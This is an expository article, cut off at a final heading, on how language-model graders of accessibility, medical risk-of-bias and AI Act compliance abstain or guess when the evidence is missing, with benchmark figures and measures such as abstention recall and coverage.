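# Abstention and guessing by language models that grade compliance when the evidence is missing

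## What it means for a grader to answer "cannot tell"

Automated compliance grading uses software to check whether a document, web page or case file meets a list of requirements. Rule-based programs have done part of this work for years, such as detecting that a PDF has no structural tags. Language models, which process text, and vision-language models, which process both images and text, have extended this work to requirements that call for some reading, such as whether a description fits its picture. A model that does this job is a *grader*. It receives some material and one requirement, the *criterion*, and returns a verdict. An auditor or another program then combines the verdicts for all the criteria into a result.

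Sometimes the material given to a grader lacks the evidence needed to judge a criterion. Suppose an organisation wants to check a PDF report against the criterion "images have adequate alternative text". Alternative text is a written description of an image, which screen-reading software speaks aloud for blind readers. Before the report reaches the grader, a conversion program turns it into plain text and drops every image along with its description. The grader receives eleven pages of prose, with no images or descriptions to assess.

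An expert with the original PDF could reach one of three verdicts. The report *passes* if each image has a description that conveys what the image shows. It *fails* if a chart has no description, or one that reads only "Figure". The verdict is *not present* if the report contains no images, since the criterion then has nothing to apply to. A grader with only the plain text cannot choose among these, so its correct verdict is *cannot tell*, meaning that the material supplied is not enough to decide the criterion. *Not present* is an easy mistake to make, because the extract would look the same whether the report never had images or the converter removed them. A phrase such as "as Figure 2 shows" would rule out *not present* but still leave pass and fail open.

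A grader *abstains* when it returns "cannot tell" instead of a pass or fail. An *undecidable case* is a pair of document and criterion for which "cannot tell" is the correct answer. A pass or fail on such a case is an *unsupported verdict*, or guess. Whether a case is undecidable depends on what the grader received, so the same report becomes decidable once somebody supplies the original file. A guess can be correct. If the report's images do have good descriptions, a grader that answered "pass" from the plain text was right by luck, and the auditor had no reason to rely on its verdict.

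### Where the four verdicts come from

The labels come from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the web's technical standards. Its *Evaluation and Report Language (EARL) 1.0 Schema*, a vocabulary for exchanging test results between accessibility tools, has five outcome values: passed, failed, cannot tell, inapplicable and untested. "Cannot tell" means it is unclear whether the subject passed or failed. According to the schema, this usually happens when an automated test needs human judgement to reach a definite decision.

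W3C's *Accessibility Conformance Testing (ACT) Rules Format 1.1* (2026), a standard for writing accessibility tests, defines "cannot tell" more exactly. A basic rule must list its inputs, such as a web page's element structure or styling. It then describes which parts of the page it applies to (the test targets) and what must be true of them (the expectations). A target passes if it meets every expectation and fails otherwise. If there are no targets, the outcome is "inapplicable". The outcome is "cannot tell" when the tester cannot fully determine whether the expectations hold, or cannot determine whether the rule applies. The stripped PDF is an example of the second case, because the grader does not know whether there is an image to test. Comparing the inputs a rule needs with what the grader received is also a nearly mechanical way to check for undecidable cases.

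These tests are based on the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), in which each criterion is a statement that is either true or false of given content, with no third value. W3C's *WCAG Evaluation Methodology (WCAG-EM) 2.0* (2026), a procedure for auditing whole websites and other digital products, therefore treats a criterion with no relevant content as satisfied. For example, a page without video passes the requirements on video, and the evaluator may add "not present" as an optional note. "Cannot tell" was contentious because it can't be converted to a pass in this way.

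In 2014 members of a W3C task force argued over whether to keep "cannot tell" in a reporting tool for auditors. One consultant objected that the guidelines allow only pass and fail, and Abou-Zahra (2014), of W3C's staff, proposed renaming "inapplicable" to "not present" and dropping "cannot tell". Fiers (2014) defended the label, arguing that a tool that tests only part of a criterion can find a failure but cannot establish a pass, so it should report either "failed" or "cannot tell". Fiers added that a junior auditor could use the label to mark what a senior colleague should check. Warren (2014) replied that the label would mean nobody had checked the site properly, which "makes the result meaningless". Fiers granted that in a finished audit every criterion is marked passed, failed or not present.

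The label "cannot tell" remained in use without much of a definition. When a researcher asked what it meant, Abou-Zahra (2019) answered that the tool's results "do not seem to be clearly defined". W3C's *Session 4*, a talk about a newer version of the tool, still lists the label, and Kumar, Padath and Wang (2025), in *Benchmarking PDF Accessibility Evaluation*, took their four labels for testing graders from the same source. For Fiers, at least, "cannot tell" was a note to a colleague who would come back to the open item. An automated audit may have no such colleague, in which case "cannot tell" is the final result.

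### When silence is a failure

When a report omits information, whether a grader can reach a verdict depends on whether the criterion is about the report itself or the events it describes. A checklist for reports of medical trials might contain the items "the report states how the researchers assigned patients to groups" and "the researchers assigned patients to groups at random". A report that doesn't mention assignment fails the first item, because the omission is itself the violation, and a grader that answered "cannot tell" would be wrong. The same report supports no verdict on the second item, because the researchers may have assigned patients at random without reporting it.

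Accessibility rules add another possibility, because having no images or video satisfies the criterion. Missing material can therefore count as a failure, a pass or neither, and the wording of a criterion does not always make clear which. "The claimant has proof of low income" could mean that the file contains a payslip or that the claimant's income is low. A benefits office may also put the burden of proof on the claimant, so that it refuses a claim over a missing bank statement although nobody knows what the account holds. Even then, it helps to record "cannot tell" for the fact and apply the burden of proof as a separate step, so that the office can distinguish claimants who forgot a page, and should be sent a letter asking for it, from those who have too much in savings.

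A missing statement counts as a failure only if the grader has the whole document. If the software passes along only the first 20 pages of 60, the required statement may be on page 45, so the grader can't tell whether the document meets a disclosure rule, just as it can't tell whether a rule about the world outside the document has been met.

### Ambiguous criteria and unskilled graders

Even when the grader has the images, experts may still disagree about the correct rating. For example, if the point of a chart is that hospital admissions doubled, the description "bar chart of hospital admissions, 2015 to 2024" is adequate under some readings of "adequate" but not others, and seeing more of the document won't settle the matter. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation. A later version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge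 Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, calls it *rating indeterminacy*, meaning that the criterion has several valid interpretations, so a rater may find more than one rating correct.

Raters usually work under *forced choice*, which means they must pick a single option, yes or no. Under *response set* elicitation, they mark every option that seems reasonable, so a yes/no task has three possible responses: yes, no, or both. Forced choice cannot distinguish raters who find both answers reasonable from those who find only one reasonable. Adding a "maybe" option fixes this, provided that the instructions tell raters to choose it whenever both answers seem reasonable.

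Guerdan and colleagues express the loss as *O* = *F*(*E*θ), where θ is the distribution of response sets that raters would give if they worked carefully, *E* is a matrix of error rates for lapses of attention, and *F* holds the probability that a rater with a given response set picks each single option. *F* can distort a comparison between people and graders even when nobody makes an error. Suppose every human rater and the grader would mark "both" for some description. When forced to choose, the humans pick "yes" 70% of the time and the grader picks it 20% of the time. If the choices are independent, human and grader agree in 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38% of comparisons, although their response sets are identical. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* found that validating with forced-choice ratings selected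 graders that performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

An auditor can resolve a "cannot tell" by fetching the file that has the missing evidence, but a "maybe" of this sort comes from indeterminacy and needs a more precise criterion. For example, the criterion could require a chart's description to state the main trend.

A grader may also abstain because it lacks the ability to decide. The junior auditor in Fiers's example has all the evidence but is unsure. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, separates these conditions formally. A function *a*(*x*) measures how far anyone can answer the query *x*, *c*(*x*, *y*) measures the model's confidence in its answer *y*, and *h* measures whether the query and answer accord with human values. The system abstains fully if any of them is zero. In grading, a case is undecidable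 when *a* is zero. When *a* is high and *c* is low, the evidence suffices and a better grader would decide. The audit log shows "cannot tell" in both cases. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) similarly distinguishes between decisive evidence that is missing from the supplied text and facts that the judging model does not know, but it prescribes searching for evidence in both cases.

The recorded verdict may not be the grader's own, because software around the grader may overwrite it, for instance when the grader has not tied a pass to a passage in the source. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) compared ten judging models on fact-checking and found that such rules removed a correct verdict more than twice as often as they produced one. In the overall accuracy figures, the problem looked like a model that abstained too often. The researchers found the defect only when they recorded verdicts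 before and after the rules ran. Some studies also pool labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) counts "NA" and "cannot assess" together as abstentions, so its totals may mix "not present" with "cannot tell".

### Counting abstentions and guesses

Labels for missing evidence existed before language-model graders. In 2018, the reading test SQuAD 2.0 combined about 100,000 questions with more than 50,000 others that could not be answered from the accompanying paragraph. FEVER, released the same year, is a collection of some 185,000 claims to check against Wikipedia, each labeled "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info".

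A hypothetical audit of 100 cases shows how the usual measures relate to each other. For simplicity, "not present" is never the right verdict. Eighty cases are decidable and 20 are not. The grader abstains on 8 of the undecidable cases and wrongly abstains on 4 of the decidable ones. It gives the right verdict on 70 of the other 76 decidable cases.

| | Decidable | Undecidable | All |
|---|---|---|---|
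| Correct pass or fail | 70 | – | 70 |
| Wrong pass or fail | 6 | – | 6 |
| Unsupported verdict (guess) | – | 12 | 12 |
| "Cannot tell" | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The measures follow from these counts.

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention recall | share of undecidable cases on which the grader abstains | 8/20 = 40% |
| Abstention precision | share of abstentions that fall on undecidable cases | 8/12 = 67% |
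| Over-abstention rate | share of decidable cases on which the grader abstains | 4/80 = 5% |
| Coverage | share of all cases on which the grader gives a pass or fail | 88/100 = 88% |
| Accuracy on decidable cases answered | correct verdicts as a share of verdicts on decidable cases | 70/76 = 92% |
| Accuracy over all verdicts issued | correct verdicts as a share of all passes and fails | 70/88 = 80% |

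The 12 guesses account for the entire gap between 92% and 80%. Testing the grader only on decidable cases would give 92%, although its buyer would see 80% in use.

No single measure here is enough on its own. A grader that always abstains has 100% recall but also a 100% over-abstention rate and no coverage, while one that never abstains has an over-abstention rate of 0% but also no recall. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a large test of language models on unanswerable questions, concentrates on recall because the models it covers generally had high precision. That choice is reasonable for one fixed test, but precision depends on how common undecidable cases are. If the grader from the table kept the same recall and over-abstention rate on 1,000 cases of which only 40 were undecidable, it would abstain correctly 16 times and needlessly 48 times, and its precision would fall from 67% to 25%.

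Studies also use the same names for different measures, so a reader has to check the formulas before comparing their figures. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "abstention rate" for what the table calls abstention recall, which is 40% with the table's counts. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a test on Arctic science, "abstention rate" means abstentions as a share of all responses, which would be 12% with the same counts. That paper takes its "abstention recall" from the survey by Wen and colleagues, whose version also counts wrong answers to answerable questions in the denominator. Including the table's 6 wrong verdicts gives 8/26, or 31%.

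Accuracy on the answered cases is not enough to compare two graders. A grader that answers only the ten easiest of 100 cases and gets them all right has an accuracy of 100% on what it answers, but leaves an auditor with ninety open items. Any single score over all cases depends on how much an abstention is worth relative to a right and a wrong answer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) avoids that choice by keeping coverage separate from *risk*, the share of the issued answers that are wrong. If every guess counts as an error, the grader in the table has a risk of 18/88, or 20%, at a coverage of 88%. If an operator can adjust how readily a grader abstains, each setting gives one pair of risk and coverage values, and the pairs form a curve. A smaller area under the curve of risk against coverage means a better grader. A grader with only one setting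 gives a single point. Two such graders with different coverages can be ranked only if the one with higher coverage also has lower risk.

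## Tests on documents from which the evidence is missing

To measure abstention recall, researchers need documents for which they know "cannot tell" is the right verdict. They can create these directly by taking a document with a known verdict and hiding part of it from the grader, as Kumar and colleagues did with scholarly PDFs. Other teams have tested graders on unemployment claims from Colorado and on web pages that agents browse. Published medical studies are another source, since many leave out details that reviewers need, and the reviewers' checklists often have a box for "unclear".

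### Hiding the evidence in a PDF

Kumar and colleagues selected 35 highly cited papers from a set of 20,000 published between 2014 and 2023, covering seven fields from physics to history. They assigned five papers to each of seven criteria: quality of alternative text, semantic tagging (the hidden labels that mark headings, lists and paragraphs), logical reading order, table structure, working hyperlinks, colour contrast and font readability. They edited each paper by hand in Adobe Acrobat Pro to make one version per verdict. For semantic tagging, the passing version had properly nested headings, the failing version had errors such as a third-level heading placed directly under a first-level one, and the "not present" version had no tags. For "cannot tell", they left the file unchanged but gave the grader only pictures of the pages, without the tags.

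The other criteria followed the same scheme. A grader of reading order normally received the page images, the order in which the file lists its elements, and a transcript of the screen reader's speech. In the "cannot tell" condition it received only the page images. For colour contrast the researchers withheld the colour values, and for fonts they withheld the data on size, typeface and embedding. Three criteria have no "not present" version, because every document has text in some order, colour and font. The full set had 125 documents, with 35 each for "passed", "failed" and "cannot tell" and 20 for "not present". An accessibility specialist with more than five years of auditing experience checked them all with a screen reader. The team discussed any disagreement and edited the file again where necessary.

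The graders were GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o-Vision from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google and Llama 3.2 Vision from Meta, in the versions available in February 2025. The prompts were *zero-shot*, meaning they contained instructions but no worked examples. Each prompt cited the relevant guidelines, listed sub-criteria and defined all four verdicts, including the option to abstain. The researchers ran every evaluation three times.

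Many papers were too long to grade at once, so the models graded them page by page, and the researchers gave the whole document the most conservative of its page verdicts. One page marked "failed" was enough to fail the document. If a model abstained on nine pages and guessed "failed" on the tenth, the document would therefore fail despite the nine abstentions.

### Results by verdict and by criterion

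GPT-4-Turbo had the best overall accuracy, 0.85. The overall figures hide large differences between the verdicts.

| Correct verdict | Documents | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o-Vision | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 1.5 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 35 | 86% | 71% | 97% | 83% | 77% |
| Failed | 35 | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| Not present | 20 | 55% | 45% | 35% | 40% | 0% |
| Cannot tell | 35 | 97% | 86% | 43% | 57% | 0% |
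| Average over the seven criteria | 125 | 85% | 81% | 74% | 75% | 42% |

The "cannot tell" row shows abstention recall, which ranges from 0% to 97% across models given the same documents and prompts. It has little relation to accuracy on the decidable documents. Claude 3.5 got about 69 of the 70 passing and failing documents right but guessed on 20 of the 35 undecidable ones. GPT-4-Turbo got about 61 of the 70 right and abstained on 34 of the 35. On the passing and failing documents alone, Claude 3.5 would have ranked first and GPT-4-Turbo third.

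GPT-4-Turbo made about nine errors on the 70 decidable documents, so it did not get its high recall by abstaining on everything. Its over-abstention rate would be 13% if every error were a needless abstention, but Kumar and colleagues describe some of them as confusions between "passed" and "failed", which would make the rate lower.

Acrobat's own checker, a conventional program, does abstain on two of the criteria. It returns "Needs Manual Check" for reading order and colour contrast on every document.

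The criteria differed as much as the models did.

| Criterion | Accuracy over all verdicts, worst to best model | Undecidable documents | "Not present" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative text | 40–70% | Only GPT-4-Turbo abstained | No model recognised them |
| Semantic tagging | 35–90% | Both GPT-4 models always abstained; Claude and Gemini failed some | All but Llama recognised some |
| Reading order | 27–100% | All but Llama abstained | None in the test |
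| Table structure | 45–100% | Both GPT-4 models always abstained; the others often answered "failed" | GPT-4-Turbo recognised all; the others often answered "failed" |
| Hyperlinks | 50–85% | Most models always abstained | Mixed |
| Colour contrast | 53–100% | Claude and Gemini often guessed | None in the test |
| Fonts | 47–100% | Claude often answered "passed" | None in the test |

### Why alternative text was the worst case

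On alternative text, GPT-4o-Vision, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 each scored exactly 50% in all three runs. Their precision and recall match those of a grader that gets the ten passing and failing documents right and answers "failed" for the other ten. GPT-4-Turbo's 70% fits a grader that abstained on all five undecidable documents but answered "failed" for all five "not present" ones.

For the undecidable documents, the researchers gave the models the pictures but withheld the descriptions and the file's tags. They also instructed the models not to "assume or generate hypothetical alt text". Claude 3.5 nevertheless invented descriptions in 32% of the "cannot tell" cases, judged them inadequate and failed the documents. An auditor reading the log would have seen specific criticism of descriptions that the model had made up.

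The set-up may have contributed, because the prompt quotes the guideline that every image needs a text alternative, and an image supplied without its description looks like a violation. The only sign that the description was withheld is that the file's tags are also missing from the input. Nothing in the reading-order test looks like a violation in this way, because every document has an order and a page image doesn't reveal the hidden order of the elements. Four of the five models abstained on that test.

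Colour and fonts fall in between. A page image gives a rough idea of the colours and of whether the text is legible, which seems to have been enough to prompt guesses. Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 made up colour codes and judged the contrast from them. For fonts, Claude 3.5 often passed a document because the text looked fine, although the criterion also covers whether the file embeds its fonts, which an image can't show. These results fit the idea that graders guess more when the remaining material suggests an answer. The idea is worth testing, but five documents per criterion are too few to establish it.

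### How far the labels and the sample can be trusted

The "not present" row deserves less weight than the rest, because several of its labels are open to dispute. For alternative text, Kumar and colleagues made the "not present" version by deleting the descriptions and keeping the images, according to their table of edits, although they describe the documents as having no images when they discuss the results. An image without a description violates the guideline, so "failed" is arguably the correct verdict, but models that gave it were marked wrong.

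Two other criteria have a similar problem. "Not present" is a poor fit for a PDF with no tags, because the standard requires tags. The hyperlink checklist requires cross-references such as "see Section 5" to be clickable, so a paper with every link removed may well fail. Only table structure gives a clean test, because the models graded pages that had no tables. GPT-4-Turbo graded all of those pages correctly. Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.2 often answered "failed", mistaking elements such as comment boxes and multi-part figures for badly tagged tables.

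The "cannot tell" labels are more reliable, because the researchers knew exactly what they had withheld. But the sample is small. A score of five out of five is compatible with a true rate of about one half, and running the same documents three times does not enlarge the sample. All 125 documents are versions of academic papers, so the test leaves out forms, brochures and most of what a public body publishes. The models date from 2024 and are several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a grader would do in late 2026. The finding that accuracy on decidable documents did not predict abstention is more durable.

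### Medical studies that leave out their methods

Before medical reviewers combine the results of several studies, they grade each study's *risk of bias*, meaning the chance that its design pushed the result in one direction. They fill in a form of "signalling questions", most of which are about what the researchers did, such as whether the doctor reading a scan already knew the patient's diagnosis. If the report doesn't mention it, the answer is "unclear" or "no information", which means the same as "cannot tell". Nobody has removed anything from these reports, so they show undecidable cases as they arise in practice, but the correct answer depends on the judgement of experts, who often disagree.

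In *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2*, Leucuța, Urda-Cîmpean and colleagues (2025) tested language models on QUADAS-2, a form for assessing studies that compare a medical test with an established one. They put the form's 11 questions about ten recent studies to GPT-4o, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 through the models' public websites. The prompt allowed "yes", "no", "unclear" and "not applicable". Two experts decided the correct answers, and a model's answer counted as correct only if its reasoning was also sound. Accuracy ranged from 67% for Gemini to 77% for Grok.

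The study prints every answer, which makes it possible to count the abstentions. The experts answered "unclear" to 15 of the 110 questions.

| | GPT-4o | Grok 3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered "unclear" when the experts did (of 15) | 7 (47%) | 11 (73%) | 5 (33%) | 10 (67%) |
| Answered "unclear" when the experts said yes or no (of 95) | 7 (7%) | 5 (5%) | 3 (3%) | 10 (11%) |

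Together, the models abstained in 33 of the 60 cases where they should have, or 55%. Grok 3 did better than DeepSeek V3 on both rows. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 were each wrong in half of their abstentions.

The models abstained mostly on questions about *blinding*, that is, whether the people interpreting one test knew the result of the other. Six of the 15 undecidable questions concerned blinding, and the models answered "unclear" to those 21 times out of 24, compared with 12 times out of 36 for the other nine. Blinding also accounts for 18 of their 25 needless abstentions. Leucuța and colleagues trace some of the errors on blinding to facts that the models overlooked. For instance, knowing the diagnosis can't sway a laboratory measurement, and the result of a later test can't influence an earlier one. The experts could answer "yes" in such cases even when the report never used the word "blinded".

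So the good score on undecidable blinding questions is weaker evidence than it looks. The models may have learned that "unclear" is a common answer to questions about blinding, and may give it without checking closely whether the report contains the answer.

The guesses also leaned in different directions depending on the question. On every question in QUADAS-2, "yes" is the reassuring answer. One question asks whether the researchers enrolled a consecutive or random sample of patients, rather than picking them. When the experts found this unclear, 11 of the models' 14 guesses were "no". The models tended to treat an unreported method as one the researchers hadn't used. On all the other questions combined, 12 of the 13 guesses were "yes". For one study, the experts could not tell whether the two tests had taken place close enough together, and three of the four models answered that they had.

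Models also had trouble with reports that contradicted themselves. One article described its patients as a "convenience" sample in one place and a "consecutive" sample in another, which are incompatible. A model picked one description and based its argument on it, whereas the experts concluded that the question could not be answered from the report.

Leucuța and colleagues also included two articles that were not studies of diagnostic tests, so the form did not apply. Grok 3 flagged the form as the wrong one and suggested others. The other three models also flagged the mismatch but answered the questions anyway, many with "not applicable". These responses were better than those most of the PDF graders gave when tables were missing, perhaps because a whole article of the wrong type is easier to spot than one missing element.

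### Graders that assume the best and graders that assume the worst

Trials of treatments have their own form, RoB 2, whose options are "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" and "no information". In *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o fill it in for ten trials of drugs for brittle bone disease. They adapted some questions for trials without a comparison group. Two human reviewers filled it in independently and agreed on a final version.

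GPT-4o and the reviewers differed most on randomisation. A sound trial assigns patients to groups at random and conceals the next assignment from the staff who enrol patients, so that they can't steer a sicker patient into one group. GPT-4o frequently answered "yes" to these questions when the report did not describe any concealment. It relied on indirect hints, such as the label "prospective RCT" (randomised controlled trial) or the reputation of the hospital that ran the trial. Li and colleagues call this an optimism bias. The hints have some value, since a reputable hospital probably does conceal assignments more often than not. But the form has "probably yes" for a reasonable inference and "no information" for missing evidence, and a plain "yes" means that the report contains the evidence.

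Li and colleagues nevertheless report high agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.778. *Kappa* measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, and the weighted version gives partial credit for near misses. Li and colleagues scored "yes" as 1, "probably yes" as 0.75, "no information" as 0.5, "probably no" as 0.25 and "no" as 0. If the reviewers find no information and the model guesses "probably yes", the guess counts as a near miss, the same as answering "probably yes" when the reviewers said "yes". Even a guess of "yes" counts as only half wrong. Because this scale treats abstention as the midpoint between yes and no, it understates how wrong guesses are, and a model that seldom abstains can still get a high kappa.

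GPT-4o was already an old model when that study came out. Adam, Agai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, used two newer models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3, on 128 observational studies of PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Observational studies have no random assignment. On the form used to assess them, each of eight sources of bias can be rated "low", "probably low", "probably high", "high" or "not applicable", but there is no "unclear" option. Human reviewers marked the passages relevant to each rating, and the models received these passages instead of the whole paper.

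GPT-5-mini gave the same rating as the human consensus in 64.5% of cases, a stricter one in 32.6% and a more lenient one in 2.9%. Gemini-3 also tended to be stricter. The newer graders appear to err in the opposite direction from GPT-4o in the trial study.

The imbalance arises partly because the reviewers had rated 924 of the 1,007 cases "low", the bottom of the scale, where GPT-5-mini could disagree only by being stricter. In the other 83 cases it could err either way, and the published counts imply that it was more lenient 29 times and stricter 19 times. Still, the human reviewers couldn't go below "low" either, and each matched the consensus in 87.5% to 91.4% of cases. GPT-5-mini rated about a third of the "low" cases more strictly, far more often than a second human would, though usually by only one step, to "probably low".

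How much of the strictness comes from missing information can't be determined from these ratings. Without an "unclear" option, a grader that finds too little information in a passage has to rate the risk as higher, which looks the same as a real objection to the study's methods. For 12 papers, the models could not rate at least one source of bias, in some cases because the reviewers had supplied no passage. Adam and colleagues left those ratings out of the results, which removed some of the clearest undecidable cases.

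Adam and colleagues put each case to GPT-5-mini five times, and it gave the same rating every time in 62% of cases. For three of the eight sources of bias, including the selection of participants, the figure was below 50%. These changes may mean that many of the ratings were not firm. A person who kept changing an answer like this would probably tick "unclear" if the form allowed it, though a model can also switch between "low" and "probably low" because the line between them is vague.

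No single correction would fix all these graders. When evidence was missing, Claude 3.5 tended to answer "passed" in the PDF tests, while Gemini 1.5 tended to answer "failed". The models in the QUADAS-2 study gave unfavourable judgements on sampling and favourable ones on nearly everything else. An auditor who knew only that a grader guesses on half of its undecidable cases could not tell whether its results were too harsh or too generous. The auditor would have to check this for each model and each criterion.

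### AIReg-Bench: a test with no way to abstain

The European Union's AI Act places requirements on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that score people's credit or filter job applications. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models can judge compliance with the Act from a system's technical documentation. Companies rarely publish such documents, so the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini write 120 excerpts about fictional systems. They steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards violating one of five articles of the Act, on subjects such as data quality and human oversight.

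Six people with legal training graded the excerpts, with three graders for each. They scored compliance from 1, "very low probability of compliance", to 5, "very high probability". Ten models then scored the same excerpts, and Marino and colleagues compared each model's score with the median of the three human scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest, matching the median on 60% of the excerpts and scoring within one point of it on all but seven.

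The scale has no "cannot tell" option. Its midpoint, 3, stands for a "moderate probability of compliance", and the human graders were told not to choose it automatically when uncertain. They could put a cross in a separate column if they found an excerpt difficult to assess, but few did. The models' instructions mention the same column, but the required output format allows only scores and explanations. A model could therefore flag a difficult case only in its explanation, which the comparison of scores doesn't include.

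The way the excerpts were produced also kept undecidable cases rare, because the prompt for inventing violations excluded those that consist of "missing details" in the documentation. This was reasonable for a benchmark about faulty systems rather than faulty paperwork, but incomplete paperwork is common in real audits.

Some gaps still got into the excerpts. Marino and colleagues print one excerpt in full, about a system that predicts traffic hazards from data gathered mostly in wealthy city centres. Two of the experts gave it a 3. One complained, among other things, that the excerpt did not discuss the effect of the measures against bias. The other found that it described the remaining bias clearly but that the measures were insufficient. The first objection is a reason to ask the company for its test results, and the second is a reason to change the system, but the dataset records both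 as a 3.

One argument for the scale is that a probability carries more information than an abstention. A grader with no evidence either way can answer 3, and one with a slight suspicion can answer 2. This holds only if whoever uses the score keeps it as a probability. Marino and colleagues convert the scores into two classes to calculate a further measure of accuracy, and they count 1 to 3 as non-compliant, so an undecided 3 becomes a fail.

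The models again erred in different directions. OpenAI's o3-mini scored above the human median on 54.2% of excerpts and below it on 1.7%, while its larger o3 scored above it on 20.8% and below it on 40.8%. Telling GPT-4o to be "harsh but fair" cut its average overscoring from 0.46 of a point to 0.13, but increased its average distance from the human score from 0.56 to 0.64. That pattern would be expected if the model marked down good and bad documentation alike.

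AIReg-Bench requires every grader to score every excerpt, so coverage is always 100% and the test cannot measure needless abstention. It cannot measure abstention recall either, because "cannot tell" is not the correct answer for any excerpt. Gemini 2.5 Pro's close agreement with the experts is comparable to the results in the "passed" and "failed" rows of the PDF benchmark. Claude 3.5 was nearly perfect on those rows but guessed on more than half of the undecidable documents. To find out whether Gemini also guesses about compliance with the AI Act when evidence is missing, somebody could delete the paragraphs on bias from the traffic excerpt, add "cannot tell" to the scale and run the test again.

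## The view that graders do not notice missing evidence

In tests by Kumar and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed PDFs over image descriptions it had never received. It may not have noticed that the descriptions were missing. The strongest form of this view holds that a grader treats anything on the right subject as evidence. It would abstain when a file is empty or about something else, and fail most often when the file is on topic but lacks the one fact that would decide the criterion. Suppose a benefits office has to check that a claimant earned less than $1,000 in March, and the file contains the claimant's payslips for January, February and April, all below $1,000. On this view, the grader will probably answer "pass".

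If this view is right, abstention recall should be high on blank or irrelevant material and fall as the material becomes more relevant to the criterion. The remedy would be to make graders better at detecting missing evidence, for instance by training them on relevant material that lacks the needed evidence. But a grader might also detect that evidence is missing and give a verdict anyway. That would produce many of the same guesses, so counting guesses can't show which explanation is correct.

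### Sufficient context

Much of the evidence comes from *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a search program fetches passages and a language model answers a question from them. A wrong answer may mean that the model misread the passages or that they did not contain the answer. To separate these cases, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as *sufficient* for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in it. A plausible answer must be of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace, but it need not be true, so someone can label context as sufficient or insufficient without knowing the correct answer.

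The definition is strict about missing links. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the context also includes that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

People used this definition to label 115 pairs of question and context. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, gave the same label for 93% of them. Joren and colleagues then used Gemini to label three larger sets of questions. In one of these sets, Musique, whose questions require facts from several passages, 55.4% of the questions came with insufficient context.

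Adding retrieved passages made models abstain less. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on 100% of questions without passages and on 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is appropriate, since the passages answer some of the questions. But when the context was insufficient, every model gave a wrong answer in many cases instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context at all may raise a model's confidence, which is close to the view that graders do not notice missing evidence.

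The models also correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions that had insufficient context. Some of these were yes/no questions, which a guess gets right half the time, and in others the model had learned the missing fact in training. Joren and colleagues count such answers as successes because they want a model to combine the passages with what it learned in training. In a compliance audit, these answers would be unsupported verdicts, so counting only the wrong answers understates how often a grader that behaved the same way would guess.

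### Missing passages and misleading ones

Joren and colleagues took the passages as the search program returned them. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, controlled what was missing by giving a model the same questions with different sets of five passages. In the "missing" condition, Setiawan replaced every passage that contained the answer with one that the search program had ranked highly but that did not contain it. In the "misleading" condition, one passage supported a wrong answer and the other four contained no answer. For example, one passage identified the singer of a song as Tami Lynn, and Setiawan changed only the name, to Anne Archer.

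The models were small: Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. When the prompt told them to abstain if the context did not contain enough information, they answered at most 1% of the questions in the missing condition but 41.6% on average in the misleading condition, where 63% of their answers repeated the planted name. Asking the models to reason step by step about whether the context was sufficient lowered the answer rate in the misleading condition only to 37.8%. Setiawan also had the models answer each question a second time from memory, and discarded the answer drawn from the passages if a confident answer from memory conflicted with it. This lowered the rate to 13.3%, but it also discarded about half the correct answers the models had given from good passages.

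The striking failure on misleading passages comes from relying on false evidence, not from failing to notice that evidence is missing. By the definition of Joren and colleagues, a passage that credits the song to Anne Archer is sufficient context. A grader makes the same kind of mistake when it passes a claim because of a forged payslip. An instruction to check for enough evidence can't catch this mistake, because the false evidence does support the verdict.

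Only the missing condition tests the view, and its result goes against it. Although all five passages were on topic, models far weaker than the ones Joren and colleagues used still abstained almost every time. With good passages, the instruction also lowered the share of questions that the models answered from 91.7% to 79.3%, and nearly half of the lost answers had been correct.

Abstaining was easier here than it would be in an audit, for two reasons. Setiawan removed all the passages that contained the answer, whereas the insufficient contexts in Musique often include part of a chain of facts. The questions also asked for a name, a date or some other phrase that the model had to find in the text. A grader can always answer pass or fail without finding anything.

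### How researchers make "not enough information" examples

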